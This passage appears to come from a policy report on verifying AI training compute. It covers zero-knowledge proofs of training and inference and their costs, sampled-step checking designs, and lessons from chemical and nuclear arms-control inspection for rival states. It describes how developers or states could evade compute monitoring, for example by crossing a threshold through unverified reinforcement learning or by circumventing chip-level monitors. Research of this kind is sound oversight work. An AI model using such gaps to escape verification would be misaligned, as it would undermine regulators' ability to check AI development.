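AI chips calculate with rounded decimals, but proof systems use a finite field, meaning whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, so the developer first has to convert the model. For example, to multiply 0.37 by 1.24, a prover that stores numbers as hundredths multiplies 37 by 124 and gets 4,588 ten-thousandths, which it has to round to 46 hundredths before it can continue. Multiplication is easy to prove in a finite field, but the prover has to justify the rounding separately.

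Some proof systems also use numbers about 256 bits long, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a November 2026 study of proof costs. Each number fills eight 32-bit words, so multiplying two of them by long multiplication takes 64 smaller multiplications. AI chips get most of their speed from circuits for 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, which provers did not use until very recently.

Neural networks also need operations other than addition and multiplication, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. For these, the prover and verifier agree on a table of valid input-output pairs, and the prover shows that every pair it used appears in the table. This is called a lookup. A table for a function of one 16-bit number has 65,536 rows, and the prover needs a lookup for every number that passes through the function, in every layer and for every token.

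The prover must also commit to the intermediate values, since it could otherwise adjust them to fit a false result. Proving one fine-tuning step on a 7-billion-parameter model uses about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, roughly 200 times the size of the weights. The computation fits on one chip only because the prover processes one layer at a time.

Proofs save work on matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a model's arithmetic. To check that A × B = C, a verifier can pick a random list of numbers r and test whether

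A × (B × r) = C × r

A wrong C almost always fails this test. For square matrices with 16,384 rows, the test takes about 800 million multiplications, compared with 4.4 trillion for the full product. Most provers for large language models use sumcheck, a more elaborate method with a similar purpose.

In training, the backward pass roughly triples the number of matrix multiplications, and the optimizer adds divisions and square roots. The developer has to prove all of this for each of the 2.8 million steps in the 33-day run.

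### Where the proving time goes

The November study measured six provers and found that no single operation dominates the proving time. One of them, VeriLoRA, proves steps of LoRA fine-tuning, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Opening the commitments took 47% of the proving time for a 7-billion-parameter model and a 64-token text. That share fell to 26% with 2,048 tokens, because opening the fixed weights still took about 11.5 seconds while other operations took longer. Lookups took between 27% and 39% of the proving time.

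The breakdown differed in other systems. zkLLM, which proves inference, spent 44% of its time recalculating the model in the finite field when the text had 2,048 tokens. In ZKTorch, making commitments took the largest share, at 56%. In a test of one model block with Expander, sumcheck took at least 80%.

Hardware that speeds up one operation speeds up the whole proof by less. The Chimera system made sumcheck eight times faster, but complete proofs were only 1.3 to 1.6 times faster. The study also tested four software changes meant to speed up zkLLM. Some of them slowed it down, and total proving time only fell from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds.

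A proof can be impossible to generate on a chip with too little memory. The proof for a fine-tuning step on a 13-billion-parameter model was too large for a chip with 40 gigabytes of memory, but finished in 327 seconds on one with 80 gigabytes.

### What existing systems can prove

The earliest system in the table below comes from *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023). *zkLLMPoT* gives the time for Kaizen, a 2024 system for proving the training of image models. The most recent system is FlashProve, which Anthropic presented in November 2026 in *Progress on provable inference for large language models*. Pogorelec (2026) reports its costs in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

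| System | Model | What it proves | Prover time | Proof size, where available | Hardware, where available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL (2023) | 10 million parameters | Training steps | 0.86 seconds per step | 0.03 kilobytes per step, plus 8.7 of commitments | One A100 |
| Kaizen (2024) | VGG-11, an image model | Training steps | About 15 minutes per step | – | – |
| VeriLoRA (2026) | 13 billion parameters | LoRA fine-tuning steps | About 250 seconds per step | – | One A100 |
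| zkLLMPoT (October 2026) | 13 billion parameters | A finished model's score on chosen text | 131 seconds for the main operations on 512 tokens | – | One A100 |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | 400 billion parameters, 17 billion active | That a model wrote a reply | One second per 110 tokens | 18.8 megabytes for 1,024 tokens | One H100 |

These times are not directly comparable because the systems differ in what they prove, how much data they process at once and how secure they are.

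zkDL needed 49 seconds per step when it proved each operation in turn. It got below one second by combining the proofs for up to 1,024 steps, which works because the same operations repeat in every layer and every step. But each step covered only 64 small images. If the cost grew in proportion to the number of parameters and examples, proving one step of the 33-day run would take an A100 about 45 years. The step itself takes 16,000 H100s about a second, or 4.4 chip-hours, so the proof would need roughly 90,000 times as much chip time.

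VeriLoRA reports that a proof takes about 1,000 times as long as the fine-tuning step. The November study puts the slowdown at up to 11,100 times for a 7-billion-parameter model, but this looks too high. That figure would imply that an ordinary step on 2,048 tokens takes 0.023 seconds, whereas an A100 at its peak 16-bit speed would need about 0.09 seconds for the forward pass alone.

zkLLMPoT proves only a finished model's score, so its cost is the same whether training took a thousand steps or a million.

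Some of the code is still at an early stage. In the version of zkLLM that the November study modified, a proof still passed after someone changed the model's weights, because the code did not tie the weights' values to the claim.

### Why inference figures don't carry over to training

FlashProve lets a company commit to a model and later prove that this model produced a particular reply. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help check compliance with rules for pacing AI development. Generating a proof took about 72 times as much chip time as running the model normally, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. Checking a proof for 1,024 tokens takes about 17 seconds. The team proved the protocol's security in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, but Pogorelec notes that the team doesn't guarantee that the running code matches the protocol.

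If the same overhead applied to training, the developer's 16,000 chips would need six and a half to eight and a half years to prove the 33-day run. The real overhead would probably be higher, mostly because FlashProve covers only the forward pass. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a full language model in the arithmetic that AI chips use.

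Rounding matters more in training than in inference. Most inference provers work on a copy of the model converted to whole numbers, and the slightly different rounding rarely changes a reply significantly. In training, small differences accumulate over the steps, so a proof about the converted run would describe different final weights from the ones the developer has.

The weights also stay the same in inference. FlashProve takes 39 minutes to commit to them, and that one commitment covers about 16 million requests. In training, the weights change at every step, so the developer would need a new commitment each time. Making these commitments might be practical on its own. If the time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, one chip would take about 20 minutes to commit to 200 billion of them, so about 1,200 additional chips could keep up with one step a second. Committing to the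 optimizer's records too, usually two more numbers per parameter, would roughly triple the number of additional chips.

### What it would cost to prove a $100 million run

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that Baker and colleagues estimated zero-knowledge proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. A $100 million training run would cost about four times as much as the 33-day run would at $2 per chip-hour. If it has a million steps, each step costs $100. The table compares the cost of proofs at the 500,000-fold overhead and at two lower ones.

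| Overhead | Whole run | One step | 300 sampled steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 (estimate for training) | $50 trillion | $50 million | $15 billion |
| 1,000 (VeriLoRA, fine-tuning only) | $100 billion | $100,000 | $30 million |
| 72 to 94 (FlashProve, inference only) | $7 to 9 billion | $7,200 to $9,400 | $2.2 to 2.8 million |

Proving every step would cost fifty trillion dollars, more than the United States produces in a year. Proving only a sample of 300 steps cuts the cost by a factor of more than 3,000. A sample of about that size gives a 95% chance of finding a false step if 1% are false. At the highest overhead, proving the sample would still cost 150 times as much as the training run.

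If the developer spent 1% of the training budget on proving 300 complete steps, it would have $3,300 for each, or 33 times what the step costs to run. FlashProve's overhead is more than twice that for inference, which is easier to prove. The developer could instead prove less about each step.

### Checking sampled numbers within a step

The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues takes this approach. It covers pretraining and works as follows:

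1. Once the developer has committed to its data, starting weights and description of a training step, the verifier picks random items from the data. The developer runs one step on them and proves that it followed the description.
2. During training, a background process on the chips hashes six sets of values in every layer at each step, including the layer's input and output. A network tap separately hashes the traffic between servers.
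3. The developer stores the weights from recent steps. For the 405-billion-parameter model in the paper's example, 100 steps take up 81 terabytes.
4. The verifier challenges a step and picks random positions in one set of values. The developer reloads the weights and repeats the step on ordinary AI chips.
5. A proving program takes the sampled results and the numbers behind them. It proves that they match the earlier hashes and that each result follows from its inputs.

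The proving program splits each of the chip's floating-point numbers into a sign, an exponent and a string of digits, then uses finite-field arithmetic to check that the chip multiplied, added and rounded correctly. It does this without repeating the training step or first converting the model to whole numbers. Checking each multiplication and addition takes about 90 elementary equations, called constraints.

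The shortcut for matrix multiplication fails here because rounding depends on the order of the additions, so A × (B × r) and C × r can differ slightly even when the developer is honest. The verifier therefore checks a sample of the individual results. One of the matrix multiplications in the example has 33.6 million results, each the sum of 16,384 products. Checking all of them would take about 5 × 10^13 constraints, while checking 4,605 takes about 7 × 10^9.

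If at least 1% of the results are wrong, the chance that the sample misses all of them is at most about 1 in 10^20. If only one in 10,000 is wrong, the sample misses them all 63% of the time. Missing such rare errors matters less for a compute threshold, because hiding a lot of compute affects many steps.

The sampling within each step also accounts for most of the savings. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume that a chip can process a million constraints a second and costs $2 an hour. At those rates, checking every result in one step of the example would cost about $3 billion, while a proof that samples results throughout the step would cost $14,000.

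They also suggest a mix of challenges for a run with 100,000 steps and a budget of $100 million:

| What the proof covers | Time on 1,024 chips | Cost per proof | Number of proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 20 seconds | $12 | 10,000 |
| One layer, forward or backward | 1.8 minutes | $60 | 500 |
| Six consecutive layers | 11 minutes | $360 | 100 |
| All layers of one step | 7 hours | $14,000 | 10 |

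The total is $326,000, or about 0.3% of the budget. A regulator who wanted to check only a compute threshold would need far fewer proofs, which would cost an estimated $15,000 to $25,000. The larger mix of proofs is also meant to catch other changes to the training procedure.

### Measured and projected costs

The developer would have to train slightly more slowly so that a verifier could check any step later, and would have to produce proofs when challenged. Of these two burdens, only part of the slowdown has been estimated from measurements.

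| Cost | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making training exactly repeatable | 1.6% to 8.2% of training | Measured with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s |
| Hashing intermediate values | 0.5% to 1.5% of training | Projected for an optimized program |
| Total training overhead | About 2% to 10%, or $2 to 10 million | Projected for the 405-billion-parameter model |
| Proofs for the mix of challenges | $326,000 | Projected |

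On these figures, making the run checkable would cost 6 to 30 times as much as the proofs. The paper describes its training overhead of 2% to 10% as about five orders of magnitude below the earlier estimate of 500,000-fold, but the comparison is misleading because that overhead excludes the cost of the proofs.

The measured slowdown grew with the length of the training texts, from 1.6% for 2,048 tokens to 3.9% for 4,096 and 8.2% for 8,192. The test didn't use tensor parallelism, which splits single layers among chips. When the group tested large messages between chips in the same server, settings that gave repeatable results cut communication speed by at least 64%. This could add 6% to 10% to the time for each training step, although the group thinks a custom program could avoid most of the loss.

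The proving costs assume a speed that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge may be optimistic. But even if proving were ten times slower, the mix of challenges would cost $3.3 million, about 3% of the budget. A technical obstacle seems a greater risk to the proposal than an error in the cost estimate. The researchers consider the proof of the backward pass their riskiest milestone and say that a fundamental problem there would require redesigning the protocol.

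Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months from June 2026. They expect specialized verification chips to take six to ten years. The shorter timetable depends on coordinated progress on 13 open problems. Besides the backward pass, the most urgent are faster repeatable attention (the part of a language model that compares tokens with one another) and a way to match the bytes on a network cable to the values in the developer's commitments. Nvidia's communication software has no stable public format for those bytes, and their layout changes with the software's settings.

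Ordinary hardware faults are another open problem. Chips produce a wrong number without reporting an error about once every 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours, so the 33-day run would contain between 125 and 1,250 such errors. If each affected one step, a sample of 300 steps would have a 1% to 13% chance of including at least one affected step. A single error looks the same as deliberate tampering, although the proof would detect it only if the sampled numbers included the wrong ones.

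### What the design leaves out

The design covers dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, such as DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K2, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. A description written before training can't specify which experts will process which token, so the developer would have to commit to the router's choices at every step and prove that they were correct. The traffic between chips would also depend on those choices, which makes it harder to match with the commitments.

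The network taps record only traffic between servers. Chips inside the same server exchange data over separate links, so the verifier has no independent record of tensor parallelism there. Nvidia's trusted execution environment might eventually supply one, but it is currently too slow and doesn't provide the necessary access.

A run spread over several data centers would need taps at each one. Different companies may control the links, and the verifier would have to combine records from sites with different clocks and delays.

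Reinforcement learning is probably the most serious omission for a compute threshold. The model produces its own training data at this stage, so the developer would also have to prove that the declared model wrote each attempt and that it received the right reward. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting with tasks that a program can grade, such as mathematics and code. Until someone extends the design to cover this stage, a developer could prove that its pretraining stayed below 10^25 FLOP and then exceed the threshold through reinforcement learning.

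## When the verifier is a rival state

A regulator can search the offices of a developer it suspects of lying, fine it or take it to court, but a state that suspects another state has only options that would also harm itself, such as leaving the agreement, imposing sanctions, racing to catch up or attacking. The verifying state may also be an enemy of the state whose records it reads, and could use what it learns in a conflict.

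### The trade-off between transparency and security

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models two states, one of which could arm in secret while the other monitors it. Arming is costly, so both would gain from a deal that prevents it. But a state will cheat if it expects to get away with it. Monitoring makes cheating easier to detect but can reveal other military secrets, and the monitoring state can't credibly promise not to exploit them.

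A deal therefore has to meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that cheating must not pay. Leaving out the discount for future payoffs, this means

(p + (1 − p) × d) × value of the deal ≥ p × gain from success − cost of trying

where p is the chance that a secret project succeeds in a given period and d is the chance that monitoring detects one that hasn't yet succeeded. Suppose, with invented figures, that p is 10%, the gain is 30, the cost is 1 and the deal is worth 5 to the cheater. Monitoring then has to detect at least a third of such projects in each period. If p rises to 15%, it has to detect about 65%. So the sooner a secret training run could produce a decisive model, the more closely the verifier has to watch.

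The security requirement limits how much monitoring a state can accept. The state will refuse monitoring that reveals so much that the other state would rather attack or arm than keep the deal. Suppose the most openness it can safely allow gives a 25% chance of detecting cheating, and the other state needs a higher chance than that. Then no level of monitoring satisfies both sides. Coe and Vaynman find that without this trade-off between detection and security, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the states could agree to closer monitoring.

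Iraq is their clearest case. It had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that ran his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because spies could watch the shipyards. They never agreed on limits for aircraft or armies, which would have needed inspections. Britain's Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

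A cap on the number of very large data centers might work like the naval treaties, since satellites can see the buildings. Verifying a compute threshold requires cooperation, because satellite images can't show whether a cluster trained one model or two. Coe and Vaynman expect more open states to be easier to monitor from outside, so the United States may need more cooperation from China than China needs from it.

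### Which log layer would do the most harm

| Layer | What a rival state could do with it |
|---|---|
| Power and utilization | Find the most important sites, see when a large run is under way, and judge how well the chips are working |
| Network traffic | Learn which links a run depends on, and plan how to disrupt it |
| Scheduler records | See which military or intelligence projects use the chips |
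| Code, data and saved weights | Run the model, copy the training methods, and search for weaknesses to exploit |

Disclosing the bottom layer would do the most harm, because a rival with the weights would have the model itself. Scheduler records probably come next if soldiers or spies share the cluster. Even a utilization log could hurt a state that is weaker than it appears, as Britain was. If half of its chips stood idle for lack of electricity or spare parts, a rival could learn from the log that it had less to fear.

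A verifier can check a small cluster against a compute threshold using only chip-hours, which are among the less harmful records to disclose. For a large fleet, the verifier needs evidence about individual jobs, which is more likely to reveal secrets.

### What inspectors may see and keep

The Chemical Weapons Convention covers both military sites and commercial chemical plants, so it had to protect state and trade secrets together. The *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* sets the rules for the OPCW, which carries out the inspections. The OPCW may require only the minimum information it needs, and the state that supplies the information can designate it as confidential. Inspectors may not record anything they happen to see that is unrelated to compliance. Plans and photographs needed only for inspecting one site can stay locked up at that site.

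Each staff member signs a secrecy agreement that lasts until five years after they leave, and the general duty not to disclose has no end date. A state gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee is cleared to see its confidential information. If an employee leaks it, the director-general can discipline them and, in serious cases, waive their immunity from prosecution. But the organization is not liable, so the state bears the loss.

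The convention also allows "managed access" during challenge inspections, which one member can demand at another's site on short notice. The host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may restrict sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals, or have inspectors choose a limited number of buildings at random. If it holds something back, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion another way. No state is known to have demanded such an inspection, so inspectors have used these rules only in exercises. A compute agreement could copy most of these rules, for example by letting the host replace job names with codes while the verifier chooses which clusters to examine.

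The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has similar rules. Its standard safeguards agreement forbids it to pass on what it learns, except to its governing board and to staff who need the information for their work. A state can have inspectors study a particularly sensitive design on the state's premises instead of sending the agency a copy. It can also object to individual inspectors.

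These rules have not prevented accusations. In 2012 Iran told the UN that the killers of its nuclear scientists might have used information from IAEA interviews. It made similar charges in 2025, and suspended cooperation with the agency that July, after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. No public evidence has shown that the agency was the source, although the same suspicion was justified in Iraq's case. An agency can hardly prove that it leaked nothing, and a state that believes it did may stop cooperating whether or not the belief is true.

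### Information barriers in warhead inspection

A nuclear inspector may need to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning its design. Yan and Glaser describe two approaches in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*. An attribute test checks whether the object has agreed properties, such as more than 2 kilograms of plutonium. A template test compares the object's radiation with a recording from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. In both, an information barrier hides the detailed readings and displays only whether the object passed.

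American scientists demonstrated such a system to a Russian delegation in 2000, with a yes-or-no display for six properties of plutonium. In 2009 Russia demonstrated one of its own, developed with American support, on several kilograms of plutonium. Yan's employer, China's nuclear weapons academy, completed a system similar to the American one in 2011.

None of this has led to routine use in a treaty. The host must be sure that the device doesn't leak secrets, and the inspector must be sure that it doesn't simply pass everything. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston argue that information barriers make inspection systems much more complex and both kinds of assurance harder to obtain. One American team tried to increase trust by building its device from ordinary commercial parts, bought without revealing their purpose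 and selected at random. Sealed machines for re-running AI work have the same problem, and their chips are far more complicated.

### The zero-knowledge warhead protocol

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), the same three researchers proposed a way to avoid the sensitive measurement. Their method compares a test object with a reference warhead by sending neutrons through both. The neutrons leave bubbles in an array of small detectors that contain no electronics, so neither side can hack them.

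Before the inspection, the host secretly loads each detector with a negative of the reference warhead's image. Suppose the agreed total is 5,000 bubbles, as in a simulation by Glaser (2015). If the reference warhead would add 3,000 at one position, the host preloads 2,000 there. If the test object is identical, every detector ends up with about 5,000, as it would if nothing had stood in the beam. If a fake adds 3,400 at that position, the total is 5,400, and the inspector would notice because random variation is only about 71 bubbles.

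The host could try to prepare a second negative that matches the fake. To prevent this, the inspector randomly chooses which array to use on which object. Each round has a 50% chance of exposing the mismatch, and after five rounds the chance is above 95%.

A later experiment used aluminum and steel cubes in place of warhead parts. When the object matched the reference, the seven detectors showed only random variation. They clearly detected three of four altered arrangements. The fourth, in which aluminum replaced one steel cube, produced a difference that would occur by chance about 1.3% of the time. The experiment used no nuclear material and only one beam energy and one viewing angle.

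*Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues from the US weapons laboratory Sandia, calls the inspector's late random choice valuable but identifies several weaknesses. The test shows only that the objects match, so without a trusted reference warhead, identical empty containers would pass. A failed test also reveals part of the hidden negative, and the inspector would see the whole negative if the neutron beam never switched on. Even slight misalignment could leak information over many tests. Each measurement might also take hours, whereas a computer can repeat a cryptographic test thousands of times.

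Chinese researchers have tried to do without the reference warhead. In *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm*, Lyu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) put a plastic wall with a secret pattern of filled and empty holes between the object and the detectors. The wall scrambles the image, and a neural network classifies the object by whether it contains enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon. In simulations, loose pieces with the same quantity and enrichment as a warhead also passed. This suggests the network doesn't depend on the warhead's design, but it also means a pass doesn't prove the object is a warhead. The paper gives no error rate, and the project has overcome only the first of its obstacles, according to The Star's *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector* (2025).

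### Where the comparison with warheads fails

Some of warhead verification applies directly to AI compute. A sealed compute log also makes the host commit to its evidence before the inspector chooses the test. Inspectors can check whether a total exceeds 10^25 FLOP, much as they would check for more than 2 kilograms of plutonium. The equivalent of the reference warhead is the recording of permitted AI work that a power monitor learns from, and the monitor is useless if that recording is false.

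Models, unlike warheads, are very easy to copy. Once inspectors have watched a state dismantle a warhead, that warhead is gone, but a state that deletes a forbidden model in front of them may have another copy on a hard drive. Leaks are also more serious, because a thief with model weights needs only enough chips to run them, while a thief with a warhead design still needs plutonium and a factory.

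AI secrets also lose value sooner than nuclear secrets. A warhead design can help a state without nuclear weapons for decades, but a competitor may match a model's abilities within a year. Opening old records might therefore satisfy the security requirement, though records of military use could stay sensitive for much longer. The delay would make it harder to meet the transparency requirement, since a verifier that discovers a secret run a year later may be too late to respond.

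Civilian and military work can also run on the same chips. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that arms control depends on how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how deeply it is integrated into the armed forces and the civilian economy. Both factors make AI chips hard to control. A compute threshold avoids part of the problem because it applies to a run regardless of its purpose, but inspectors checking a shared cluster could still see military jobs. *Verification for International AI Governance* therefore recommends keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible.

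### Whether the United States and China could do this soon

The same report concludes that states could not verify rules on data-center computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Its assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, including that intelligence agencies use the AI systems in question and that developers can train large models across many small sites. Its plan relies on special monitoring hardware and a data center that both sides have inspected. For AI-enabled weapons, it projects only limited verification even after five years.

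Its lead author takes a similar position in *AI Verification* (Harack 2026), writing that the United States and China could check each other's compliance "without having to spill their secrets". Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined have shown that they can run jointly inspected code on data that each side keeps private. But those three organizations were cooperating, and Harack thinks it might be foolhardy to assume that today's hardware would withstand a determined attack by either government. Baker and colleagues likewise expect that states will be able to circumvent chip features and external monitors until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programs and staff interviews could start sooner, though their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

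AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues against waiting for better technology. It proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside the other country's leading AI companies and read their messages, code and compute records. It accepts that trade secrets would leak, on the grounds that states can steal most of them anyway.

This approach could begin much sooner, but it seems to underestimate the security requirement. The article suggests that states could disrupt a rival's training by poisoning its data or attacking its chips, and full access to code and compute records would make that easier. It also cites the Soviet and American inspectors who counted each other's warheads, but those inspectors did not have unlimited access. In the 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of Soviet missile sites, then concluded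 that it could not accept them at its own. According to Coe and Vaynman, the treaty that followed provided for a sensor at a missile factory that could identify banned missiles without revealing the details of others.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, also acknowledge leaks as a drawback of their draft treaty, but consider the risk of human extinction worse. Their treaty would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, and the 33-day run would use 18 times that much compute. They believe the treaty would work technically if states adopted it now, and that the obstacle is a lack of political will. Political will could change quickly. According to the New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty after a change of leadership or social unrest can make arms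 control possible between adversaries.

Chinese views on whether such an agreement is feasible are harder to establish. State institutes in China have worked on confidential warhead inspection for years, but no comparably detailed Chinese proposal for AI compute appears to be public. The Chinese government suspects that Nvidia's chips contain backdoors, so it is unlikely to accept a system that depends on accurate reports from American chips.
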